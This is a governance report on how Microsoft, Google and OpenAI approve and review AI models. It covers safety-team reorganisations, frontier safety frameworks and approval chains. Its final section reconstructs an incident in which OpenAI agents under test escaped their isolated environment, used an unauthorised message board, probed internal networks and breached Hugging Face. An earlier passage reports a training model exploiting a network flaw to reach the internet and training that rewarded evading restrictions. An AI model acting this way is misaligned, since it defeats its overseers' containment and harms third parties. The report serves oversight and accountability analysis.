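By 2026 other people at Microsoft were doing parts of the closed team's job, which evidently still needed doing. Policy, engineering and research staff maintain guidance that translates the Standard into instructions engineers can use. In 2025 the central office also started an Emerging Technologies programme, which advises teams on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as an assistant's memory of past conversations. This is close to the work the former Ethics and Society member described. Microsoft does not present either the guidance or the programme as a replacement for the team.

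Product teams can do some safety review well without a separate ethics department. While testing MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's own image generator, developers noticed that an innocent prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. They made the filters stricter to reduce the chance of children appearing in worrying situations, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless pictures.

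The same case also shows how a concern can be lost. Bing Image Creator now uses the generator's successor, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks that developers identified for the two models. The list does not include the copying of living artists' styles, which was the main subject of the 2022 memo. Microsoft's lawyers may deal with that issue separately, or the company may have decided that the risk was acceptable. Either choice would be defensible if someone made it knowingly.

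### The board that Bing did not wait for

Microsoft's clearest sign-off rule covered the most powerful models. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft said the board's process dated to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their staff then prepared a file for the board on the model's risks and how they had measured and addressed them. Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product, because a product can include safeguards that the model lacks.

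In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. On 23 November a user posted a complaint on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum about the chatbot, Futurism later reported. Microsoft told Futurism that "Sydney", the chatbot's old code name, referred to a feature based on "earlier models" that it had begun testing more than a year before. Semafor criticised the company for not initially disclosing the Indian tests.

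In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told New York Times reporter Roose (2024) that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said that the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

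Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing ran a "small flight", or limited test, which included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the allegation Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted that Microsoft denied it. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article contains only the first denial. A reader of either could reasonably have concluded that there was little to the story. Microsoft also needed more research to establish which model it had shown to its own users, which is troubling. Either its records were poor or the spokesman did not reach the people who had them.

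The Bing team may have misunderstood the rule. A manager could see a small test as preparation for a release and assume that the board's review came later. The board's history is also unclear. Shaw said that a "predecessor" to the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023, although Microsoft had dated the joint process to 2021. If the arrangements were still changing, some people at Bing may not have known whose approval they needed.

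Other reports make an innocent mistake seem less likely. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test itself and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If The New Yorker's report is right, someone at Microsoft knew of the objection and overrode it.

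A limited test can be a good safety measure, and Microsoft used one for Copilot Cowork after reviewers had examined it. In India, Microsoft had already exposed users to the model, so the board could no longer decide whether to do so. Approving the test afterwards also gave other product groups little reason to wait for approval next time.

The rule specified who should approve the model, but it did not make the Bing team wait for approval. OpenAI did not manage Bing's staff, and it could not stop the test by withholding the model because Microsoft already had it. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI existed throughout, but Shaw commented only on the joint board and did not say whether the office had reviewed the test.

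Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the safety board also had trouble on OpenAI's side. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, once told directors that three versions of ChatGPT had been through the safety board when only one had, according to Courthouse News. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. McCauley was on the board of directors that fired Altman in 2023, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the warning signs that led to the firing. Murati had supported his return, so her account is hard to dismiss as a grudge. If their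 testimony is accurate, OpenAI's directors and senior staff relied on Altman's word about which models needed review and which had passed it, when they could have asked the safety board for its records.

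## Google: the review team split and moved

In early 2024 Google moved most of its main review team into another division rather than closing the team. In 2026 it began moving a second safety team out of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its Gemini models. By then the company had publicly named a forum that approves new models, but its policy on the most dangerous models still did not identify who accepts the risk.

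### The team that checked projects against the AI Principles

Jen Gennai founded and led Google's Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed internal projects for compliance with the AI Principles, the company's standards for developing AI. In early 2024 she left suddenly, and Google moved 90% of the team to Trust and Safety, a group within its global affairs division. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the changes left employees questioning whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

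This change was less disruptive than Meta's in 2023, because reviewers who move together can keep comparing projects and consulting each other about past decisions. Their new division handles public policy, so they were less likely to report to someone with a product to launch. Gennai's departure may have mattered more than the transfer, because a founder usually knows whom to approach when an objection stalls, and her successor must build those contacts from scratch.

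The review team was separate from Google's Ethical AI group, though the two are easy to confuse. The Ethical AI group did research and was at the centre of a public dispute in 2020 and 2021. The Star reported in *Google to reorganise AI teams in wake of researcher’s departure* (2021) that Google put the group and several fairness teams under one executive, Marian Croak, after months of turmoil following a researcher's departure. Because the dispute involved a research group, it is poor evidence about how Google reviewed its products.

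### Closer to the models

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reorganised the company's research side in April 2024. In a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, he said that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing. He promised the moves would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

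Pichai named the executives who would run Google Research, the devices business and Android, but did not name anyone for responsibility and safety. That work was now split between two parts of the company, and a product manager with an awkward case could reasonably have wondered which one to ask.

Pichai also said that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI-powered features. Common requirements can replace part of what a central team does, because reviewers in different divisions apply the same tests. But someone still has to decide whether a feature has passed and whether to grant an exception if it fails, and Pichai did not say who would make those decisions.

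In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app also joined DeepMind, under the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis. Pichai expected the change to "enable fast deployment of our new models in the Gemini app", according to AI News (2024). DeepMind now included the people who built the models, the people who released them to the public, and researchers who studied the harm they might do. A researcher who found a fault could quickly tell the right engineer, but if she wanted to delay a launch, she would be asking the head of her laboratory to delay a product he was also responsible for.

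### Who approves a release

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) gives the clearest public account of the company's approval chain. It describes separate reviews for models and for the products built on them. The *Responsibility & Safety* page on Google DeepMind's site describes another body, the Responsibility and Safety Council.

| Body | Its part in a release | Who sits on it |
|---|---|---|
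| DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Google does not name the members |
| Central risk experts and product launch forums | Review products that use the models | Google does not name the members |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Evaluates DeepMind's research and projects | In early 2026 the co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility |
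| AGI Futures Council | Gives advice on long-term opportunities and risks | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board |

Reviewing the model and the product separately makes sense because a product can add dangers that the model lacks. Gemini can recommend a bad purchase in a chat window, but in the Chrome browser it can also make the purchase. Google therefore requires the user to confirm payments first, and a second AI model can veto actions that do not match the user's request. However, if the Launch Review forum approves a model on the assumption that every product will ask before spending money, someone must tell the product reviewers.

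The forum has the strongest power in the table, since Google describes it as approving releases and most of the others as reviewing or advising. Google does not explain how the forum settles disagreements. Alphabet's directors can discuss safety on the AGI Futures Council, but that council only makes recommendations, so it does not make them answerable for any particular launch.

When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how staff had tested the model for dangerous capabilities and why the company judged it safe to deploy. The UK AI Security Institute had early access, and Google obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. This gives outsiders more evidence to examine than Meta's assurances about its automated reviews did. But Google doesn't identify who made the decision, writing only that "we" deemed the model safe. The Launch Review forum presumably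 approved it, but an investigator would still need to find out who attended and whether anyone objected.

Google also revised its AI Principles in 2025, saying the new version reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks. Launch reviewers still use the principles as a guide, so it matters who can rewrite them, as it did with Meta's chatbot rules.

### "The appropriate governance function"

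Google has a separate policy for the most dangerous models, the Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024 and has reached version 3.1. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", each defined as the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm if nobody added safeguards. One level concerns models that would help people with modest resources carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Others cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

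Before Google first releases a new model externally that might have reached the level for weapons, staff test how close it has come. If it has reached the level, they build safeguards, try to defeat them, and assess the remaining risk in writing. They must support this assessment with a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is acceptable and that others can examine. Google may not deploy the model externally until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. Models that reach the levels for AI research or misalignment need the same acceptance before any internal use that Google considers high-risk.

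These rules would have covered a case like Microsoft's test of Bing in India, because a limited test on the public is an external deployment and the decision has to come before it. Google can skip the full capability assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function has judged the remaining risk acceptable. A looser earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025), tied approval of the safety case to "general availability", which would seem to leave out limited releases.

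The weak point is that Google does not clearly identify the approver. In February 2025 it was "the appropriate corporate governance body", and in version 3.1 it is a "function", which could be a committee, a department or one executive. It may be the Launch Review forum, but neither document connects the two. If they are separate, Google needs a rule for cases where one approves a model and the other does not.

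Version 3.1 also added a one-paragraph section on governance. According to that section, responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with escalation procedures in place. A staff member at GovAI, an AI policy research group, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and thought it an improvement overall. The reviewer praised the earlier warnings and stronger security but called the governance section thin. It leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

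Google's employees may know all of this. A company also has some reason to leave names out of a public policy, because people change jobs and the list would soon be out of date. It could name posts instead, as the FTC's order does when it requires Facebook's chief privacy officer for product to certify the privacy programme.

Naming the risk owner matters because the decision takes a good deal of judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also lets assessors consider what competitors have released. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's is less likely to increase the danger by much. That reasoning may well be correct for any one release, but every developer can use it about the others. It is also the excuse Thompson examined, that someone else would have done it anyway. A named risk owner would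 at least have to defend the comparison with competitors.

The duty to seek acceptance for internal use has also changed. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) applied it to "large scale" internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. Version 3.1 applies it to "high-risk" ones. The new test fits the risk better, since a small deployment can be dangerous if the model has access to important systems. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because someone at Google has to judge which deployments are high-risk instead of just counting users.

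### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the laboratory on 5 August 2026. He replaced Hassabis, whose new role leaves him free to concentrate on the longer-term future of AI. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2026). Because he is in charge of both the model and the app, a board member at least knows whom to ask about a bad release.

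Later that month the press reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to global affairs as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described worries inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. The team's work includes assessing whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's Russian-language report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

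In 2024 Pichai had moved responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind so that they would be near the models. In 2026 a responsibility team was moving out of DeepMind, to the division that had already received most of the Responsible Innovation team. The two moves can be consistent, because researchers who design safeguards benefit from working beside the engineers, while people who judge whether a model is safe enough need more distance. The 2026 move might also bring together reviewers who had worked in separate divisions for two years.

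The move does make the team more independent of the people who build Gemini, because it no longer reports up through Kavukcuoglu. But its new division, global affairs, handles Google's lobbying and public policy, and a report that Gemini is unsafe would undercut a lobbyist who is telling a government the opposite. While a product director might press reviewers to finish quickly, a policy executive might press them to soften their findings or not put them in writing, which would damage the decision record even if the release was sound.

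Distance from DeepMind also makes the team's access to models more important. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech, lists access among the fears about the move. A tester inside DeepMind could learn from a colleague that a new version of Gemini had become much better at writing malicious code, but a tester in another division may have to request the model and wait. Google could limit the delay with a written rule stating which versions the team receives, how long before launch, and who decides if the engineers say they cannot wait.

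The approvers and the testers may now also work in different divisions. According to Google's February account, the Launch Review forum belonged to DeepMind. Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council in early 2026. If she moves with the team and keeps that seat, she could report its findings to the people who approve releases. A rule that the forum cannot approve a model until the team has submitted its results would be more dependable. Without such a rule, the forum could approve a release before the team has finished testing it.

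## OpenAI: safety teams reorganised, 2024–2026

OpenAI's published rules make the chief executive, or someone he designates, responsible for accepting the risk of a dangerous model, and are clearer on this point than Google's. The company has been less consistent about who examines the model first. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed three teams concerned with the effects of advanced AI. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a research executive. A newspaper reported that it also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies the report.

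### Teams with different jobs

Press accounts tend to list these closures together, although the teams had different jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts three dismantled safety structures. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, also counts three but lists four teams, only one of which had the job of assessing models before release. The count depends on what qualifies as a safety team.

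| Date | Change | The team's job | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closed | Research on controlling future AI systems more capable than people | Both leaders resigned; others moved to other research groups |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more powerful AI | Its leader left; others moved to other teams |
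| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closed | Promoting the company's mission | All seven moved; the leader became "chief futurist" |
| Early July 2026 | Safety teams placed under a vice president of research and safety | Various, including tests of dangerous capabilities | The head of safety systems left; others got a new reporting line |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness reportedly disbanded | Assessing models for catastrophic risk | Disputed |

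The Superalignment team worked on a long-term research problem. Quartz reported that OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Closing it may have slowed work on methods that reviewers will need in a few years, but it did not remove a step from the approval of any current product.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that his colleagues would join other teams. The team gave advice but did not approve releases. Still, an adviser of this kind can ask whether the company's approval process is good enough, which the people who run the process have less reason to do.

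The Mission Alignment team had less to do with safety review. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote its aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August. The team had seven people and its job was to explain the mission, so closing it is very weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

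### Safety moves under research

The July 2026 reorganisation affected the people who did the testing. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the work of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, included evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Stan notes that OpenAI had already placed its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

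In his memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen gave as his reason that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He wrote that it therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", and that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

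This could help catch faults earlier. To use invented figures, suppose a company finishes a new version of its model every six weeks, and a separate team needs four weeks to test it. If the testers start only when training ends, they will report when the next version is two-thirds finished, and any fault they found may already be in it. Testers who work alongside the researchers can examine partly trained versions and report faults while they are still easy to fix.

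But faster releases also make a reviewer's independence more important. When a review is rushed, somebody must be able to insist on more time, and at OpenAI that request now goes to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. She can order researchers to stop, whereas a head of safety outside research might only be able to ask them to. She can also settle a disagreement between a safety manager and a research manager herself, and the company's senior review group and board may then never learn of it.

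Leike is the best-known critic of OpenAI's priorities. When he resigned in 2024, he said that safety culture had come second to "shiny products". Adnkronos dates the remark to his resignation, while The Next Web reports that he made much the same complaint to the Financial Times about the 2026 changes. He has since worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he first made the criticism as he was leaving OpenAI, where he had led a safety team.

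Leike's complaint does not quite answer Chen's argument. Superalignment was a separate team, and by Leike's account safety still lost out to products. If he is right, the problem was the priorities of the company's leaders, and reorganising teams would have done little to fix it. Chen explained how integration would involve safety staff in decisions earlier, but not what they could do if a decision went against them.

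The Next Web connects the reorganisations with OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing and with an instruction from Sam Altman, the chief executive, to cut back on "side quests". It offers no evidence that he included safety among them. Still, a company preparing to list has good reason to look efficient, and a team that slows releases is an easy place to look for savings.

### Whether Preparedness still exists

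In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its Preparedness team as focused on "identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks". Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic a year later to lead it.

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas including biological and cyber risk. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

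"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told the Indian news site ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Next Web put the same statement at the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

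Both accounts describe separate specialists for separate kinds of risk, and The Next Web treats that arrangement as undisputed. It also reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI's denial did not name a successor to him as Head of Preparedness, a post that was still recognised weeks earlier. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still had one.

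The reporting line in OpenAI's statement does not show whether Preparedness is still a single team. Jain is in charge of safety, so the three leaders would report to her whether they were leaders within one Preparedness team or led three unrelated safety teams. The reporting line does count against The Next Web's claim that the decision now belongs to people inside the teams shipping the product. If the specialists report to Jain, they are still in the safety organisation, though that organisation now falls under research.

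OpenAI could end most of the argument by answering a few questions:

- Does anyone now hold the post of Head of Preparedness?
- Do the specialists share a manager below Jain, who sets their work and pay?
- Do they have a common staff and budget, so that testers can move from biology to cybersecurity when a model needs it?
- Who combines their findings on a model into one assessment?

The last question matters most because the risks affect one another. Suppose the biology specialist judges a model acceptable because OpenAI's monitoring would catch anyone using it to design a pathogen, while the cyber specialist has found that the model can sometimes get around monitoring. Each may have assessed their own subject correctly, but the biology specialist's judgement depends on something only the cyber specialist knows. OpenAI warns in its own rules that a model able to bypass monitoring or its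 isolated test environment could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

Losing the team name would matter little if somebody still has the job of making that connection. Otherwise, OpenAI has lost the most valuable part of the team, even if it still employs every former member. The outside assessors OpenAI began admitting in November may be able to find out whether anyone has that job.

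### From test results to the chief executive

OpenAI's rules never gave its Preparedness team the power to decide that a model had become too dangerous, although The Next Web wrote that "a named team owned that call" under the old structure. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the team evaluated models and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed its work, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Executives made the decisions and the board could reverse them, as The Star reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

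OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, keeps that order but does not name the team that does the evaluations. OpenAI could therefore break up Preparedness without changing a word of the framework. A decision goes through these stages:

1. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. They look for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
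2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level. It can first ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has reached one of those levels, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
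4. The chief executive, or a person he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. He also accepts any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. It might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model also requires them during development.

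The advisory group has no power to stop a release. The chief executive or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Management can also decide without the group, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". Members who keep recommending delay need to be reappointed by the executive whose plans they want to delay.

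On the other hand, the framework leaves little doubt about who the risk owner is. If Altman approves a model against the group's advice, he cannot plausibly claim that the decision belonged to a committee. But he can designate someone else to decide, and OpenAI does not routinely publish whom he has designated or for which models. The framework also does not require him to certify anything personally, whereas the FTC order requires Zuckerberg to do so at Meta.

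On paper, the board has more power because it can reverse the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI announced the board's safety committee in May 2024, shortly after closing Superalignment, and later chose as its chair Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. OpenAI reported that year that the committee had also looked at the safety criteria and test results for its o1 model. But under the framework, the committee gets only "visibility into processes" and any reports it requests. If management doesn't tell its members about a disagreement, they may not know to ask. This is a real concern because, according to sworn testimony, Altman misinformed an earlier board about which versions of ChatGPT had been through a safety review.

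The two OpenAI frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the conditions that might invalidate the justification, and refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

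### A rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The new version does not appear to have been published by 18 November, when OpenAI released a long account of its safety process, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force.

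The delay matters because the existing version is least complete for the most dangerous models. It gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

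By early August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this was a preliminary finding and not yet a classification. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

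That may have been a sensible response to an uncertain result. But the Frontier Governance Framework describes a more cautious practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule this out. Applying that practice to Astra would have meant halting all development until the company had set a Critical standard. Someone at OpenAI must have decided either that the stricter requirements were such a standard, or that the rule did not yet apply. An outsider could not tell from either published framework which decision was made.

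OpenAI has been setting new requirements while it works on the rewrite. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves a model by rewarding successful results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice.

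OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This closes a gap in the older framework, which applied mainly to releases and covered internal use and development only in certain cases.

The same account is vaguer about who decides. OpenAI writes that "our determinations may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. By contrast, the 2025 framework requires the group to review the reports and make a recommendation for every covered deployment, unless management chooses to act without the group.

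The word "may" could be harmless. With reviews at three stages, the company might make dozens of small determinations that do not need its most senior safety group, and those about early research might never have reached the group under the old rules. The word could also mean that OpenAI has made the group's review optional for decisions that used to require it. In either case, whoever chooses which determinations the group sees has considerable power over the outcome, and the November account does not identify that person's post.

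### The pauses and the withheld model

Since August, OpenAI has repeatedly stopped or delayed its own work:

- In early August it paused work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements.
- By 18 August it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, as did many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
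- On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese technology site's summary of the November account, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
- It held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

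These decisions are fairly strong evidence that the reorganised company can still stop work. OpenAI lost a great deal of research time to them, and withholding a new model is expensive for a company preparing to sell shares. Constantin reports that OpenAI also now requires new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need.

The later decisions are a better test of the new structure than the August slowdown of Astra. The Next Web notes that OpenAI slowed Astra only days after it had reportedly disbanded Preparedness, and warns that the order of events does not prove a connection. The old team may well have designed the tests that raised concern. By the 11-day stop in late September, the new arrangements had been in place for about two months.

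Little is public about who made these decisions. Glaese and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the August measures to reporters. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that staff could not continue the affected training runs until those runs met the new requirements, however long that took. She evidently had authority over how the pause worked, but she may not have ordered it. The Next Web wrote in August that OpenAI had not disclosed who did. In its November account, the company writes that "we" are holding models back.

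OpenAI's framework formally gives Altman or his designate every final decision on deployment, so one of them should be answerable for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But that decision could have come about in many ways. For example, the advisory group may have recommended against release and Altman may have agreed, Glaese may have withdrawn the model before it reached the group, or the board's committee may have intervened. Each would suggest something different about who holds power in the company, and OpenAI has not published enough to show which happened.

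The pauses are also limited evidence of who had the authority to stop work, because the company's leaders appear, in the published accounts, to have agreed that stopping was right, which is to their credit. None of these accounts describes a safety specialist who halted a run over a research manager's objection, or an executive who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and lost the argument.

OpenAI has at least made stopping faster. According to IT之家, a system called the Control Room can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not need its own off switch. Its practical value depends on who may give the command. An engineer on night duty who can give it on her own judgement has real authority to stop a problem she is close to, but if she has to wake a vice president first,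 the 35 seconds begin only after that conversation.

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

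The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. The state left room to add up to a hundred others but did not name any executive. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will probably ask for internal records of who approved what. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. For the chief executive's final decision, it promises only to publish its reasons when it makes a major deployment. Under the framework, he could therefore overrule the group on a training run or an internal test without having to write down why.

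## The Hugging Face incident: warnings seen by separate teams

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Different groups of OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the breach, and the leaders who handled the last warning did not know what the first group had seen. The dates OpenAI has published show how this knowledge was divided inside the company, but it has published much less about who should have passed the knowledge on or stopped the tests.

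### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team, which OpenAI does not identify | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no escalation and no stop |
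| 27 June | On-call responders, after a security alert | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using the message board and probing the internal network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders and leaders dealing with an outage | An internal software service had an administrator-level compromise. The leaders did not know about the message board | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
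| 16–17 July | Staff who learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach | Nothing yet that tied the breach to OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Security responders, after another alert | On 20 July, that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, about 46 days after the internal team's sighting, 14 days after the June alert and six days after the outage alert. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, four days after it had contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls this sequence "a stunning turn of events".

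### Who could have stopped it

The late-May warning is the hardest to assign to anyone. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as seeing the problem in May and letting the evaluation run. But most of the May activity that OpenAI describes happened in training runs, so whoever ran the training was probably the person who could stop it, and the manager of the July test may have had no say.

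If someone had reported the problem in May, OpenAI might have fixed its model training as well as its network. While agents had access to the message board and the internet, OpenAI was training the research model that later drove the breach. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which made them more likely to try again.

OpenAI has not published the escalation rules that applied to the internal team. It has since promised "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns", so the old ones were presumably not clear enough. The team may also have seen nothing unusual, because agents often cheat on their tasks and researchers are used to finding and correcting it. A security engineer who saw the same agent on the internet might have treated it as an intruder. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety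 or security incident, so each group can easily assume that the other should handle it.

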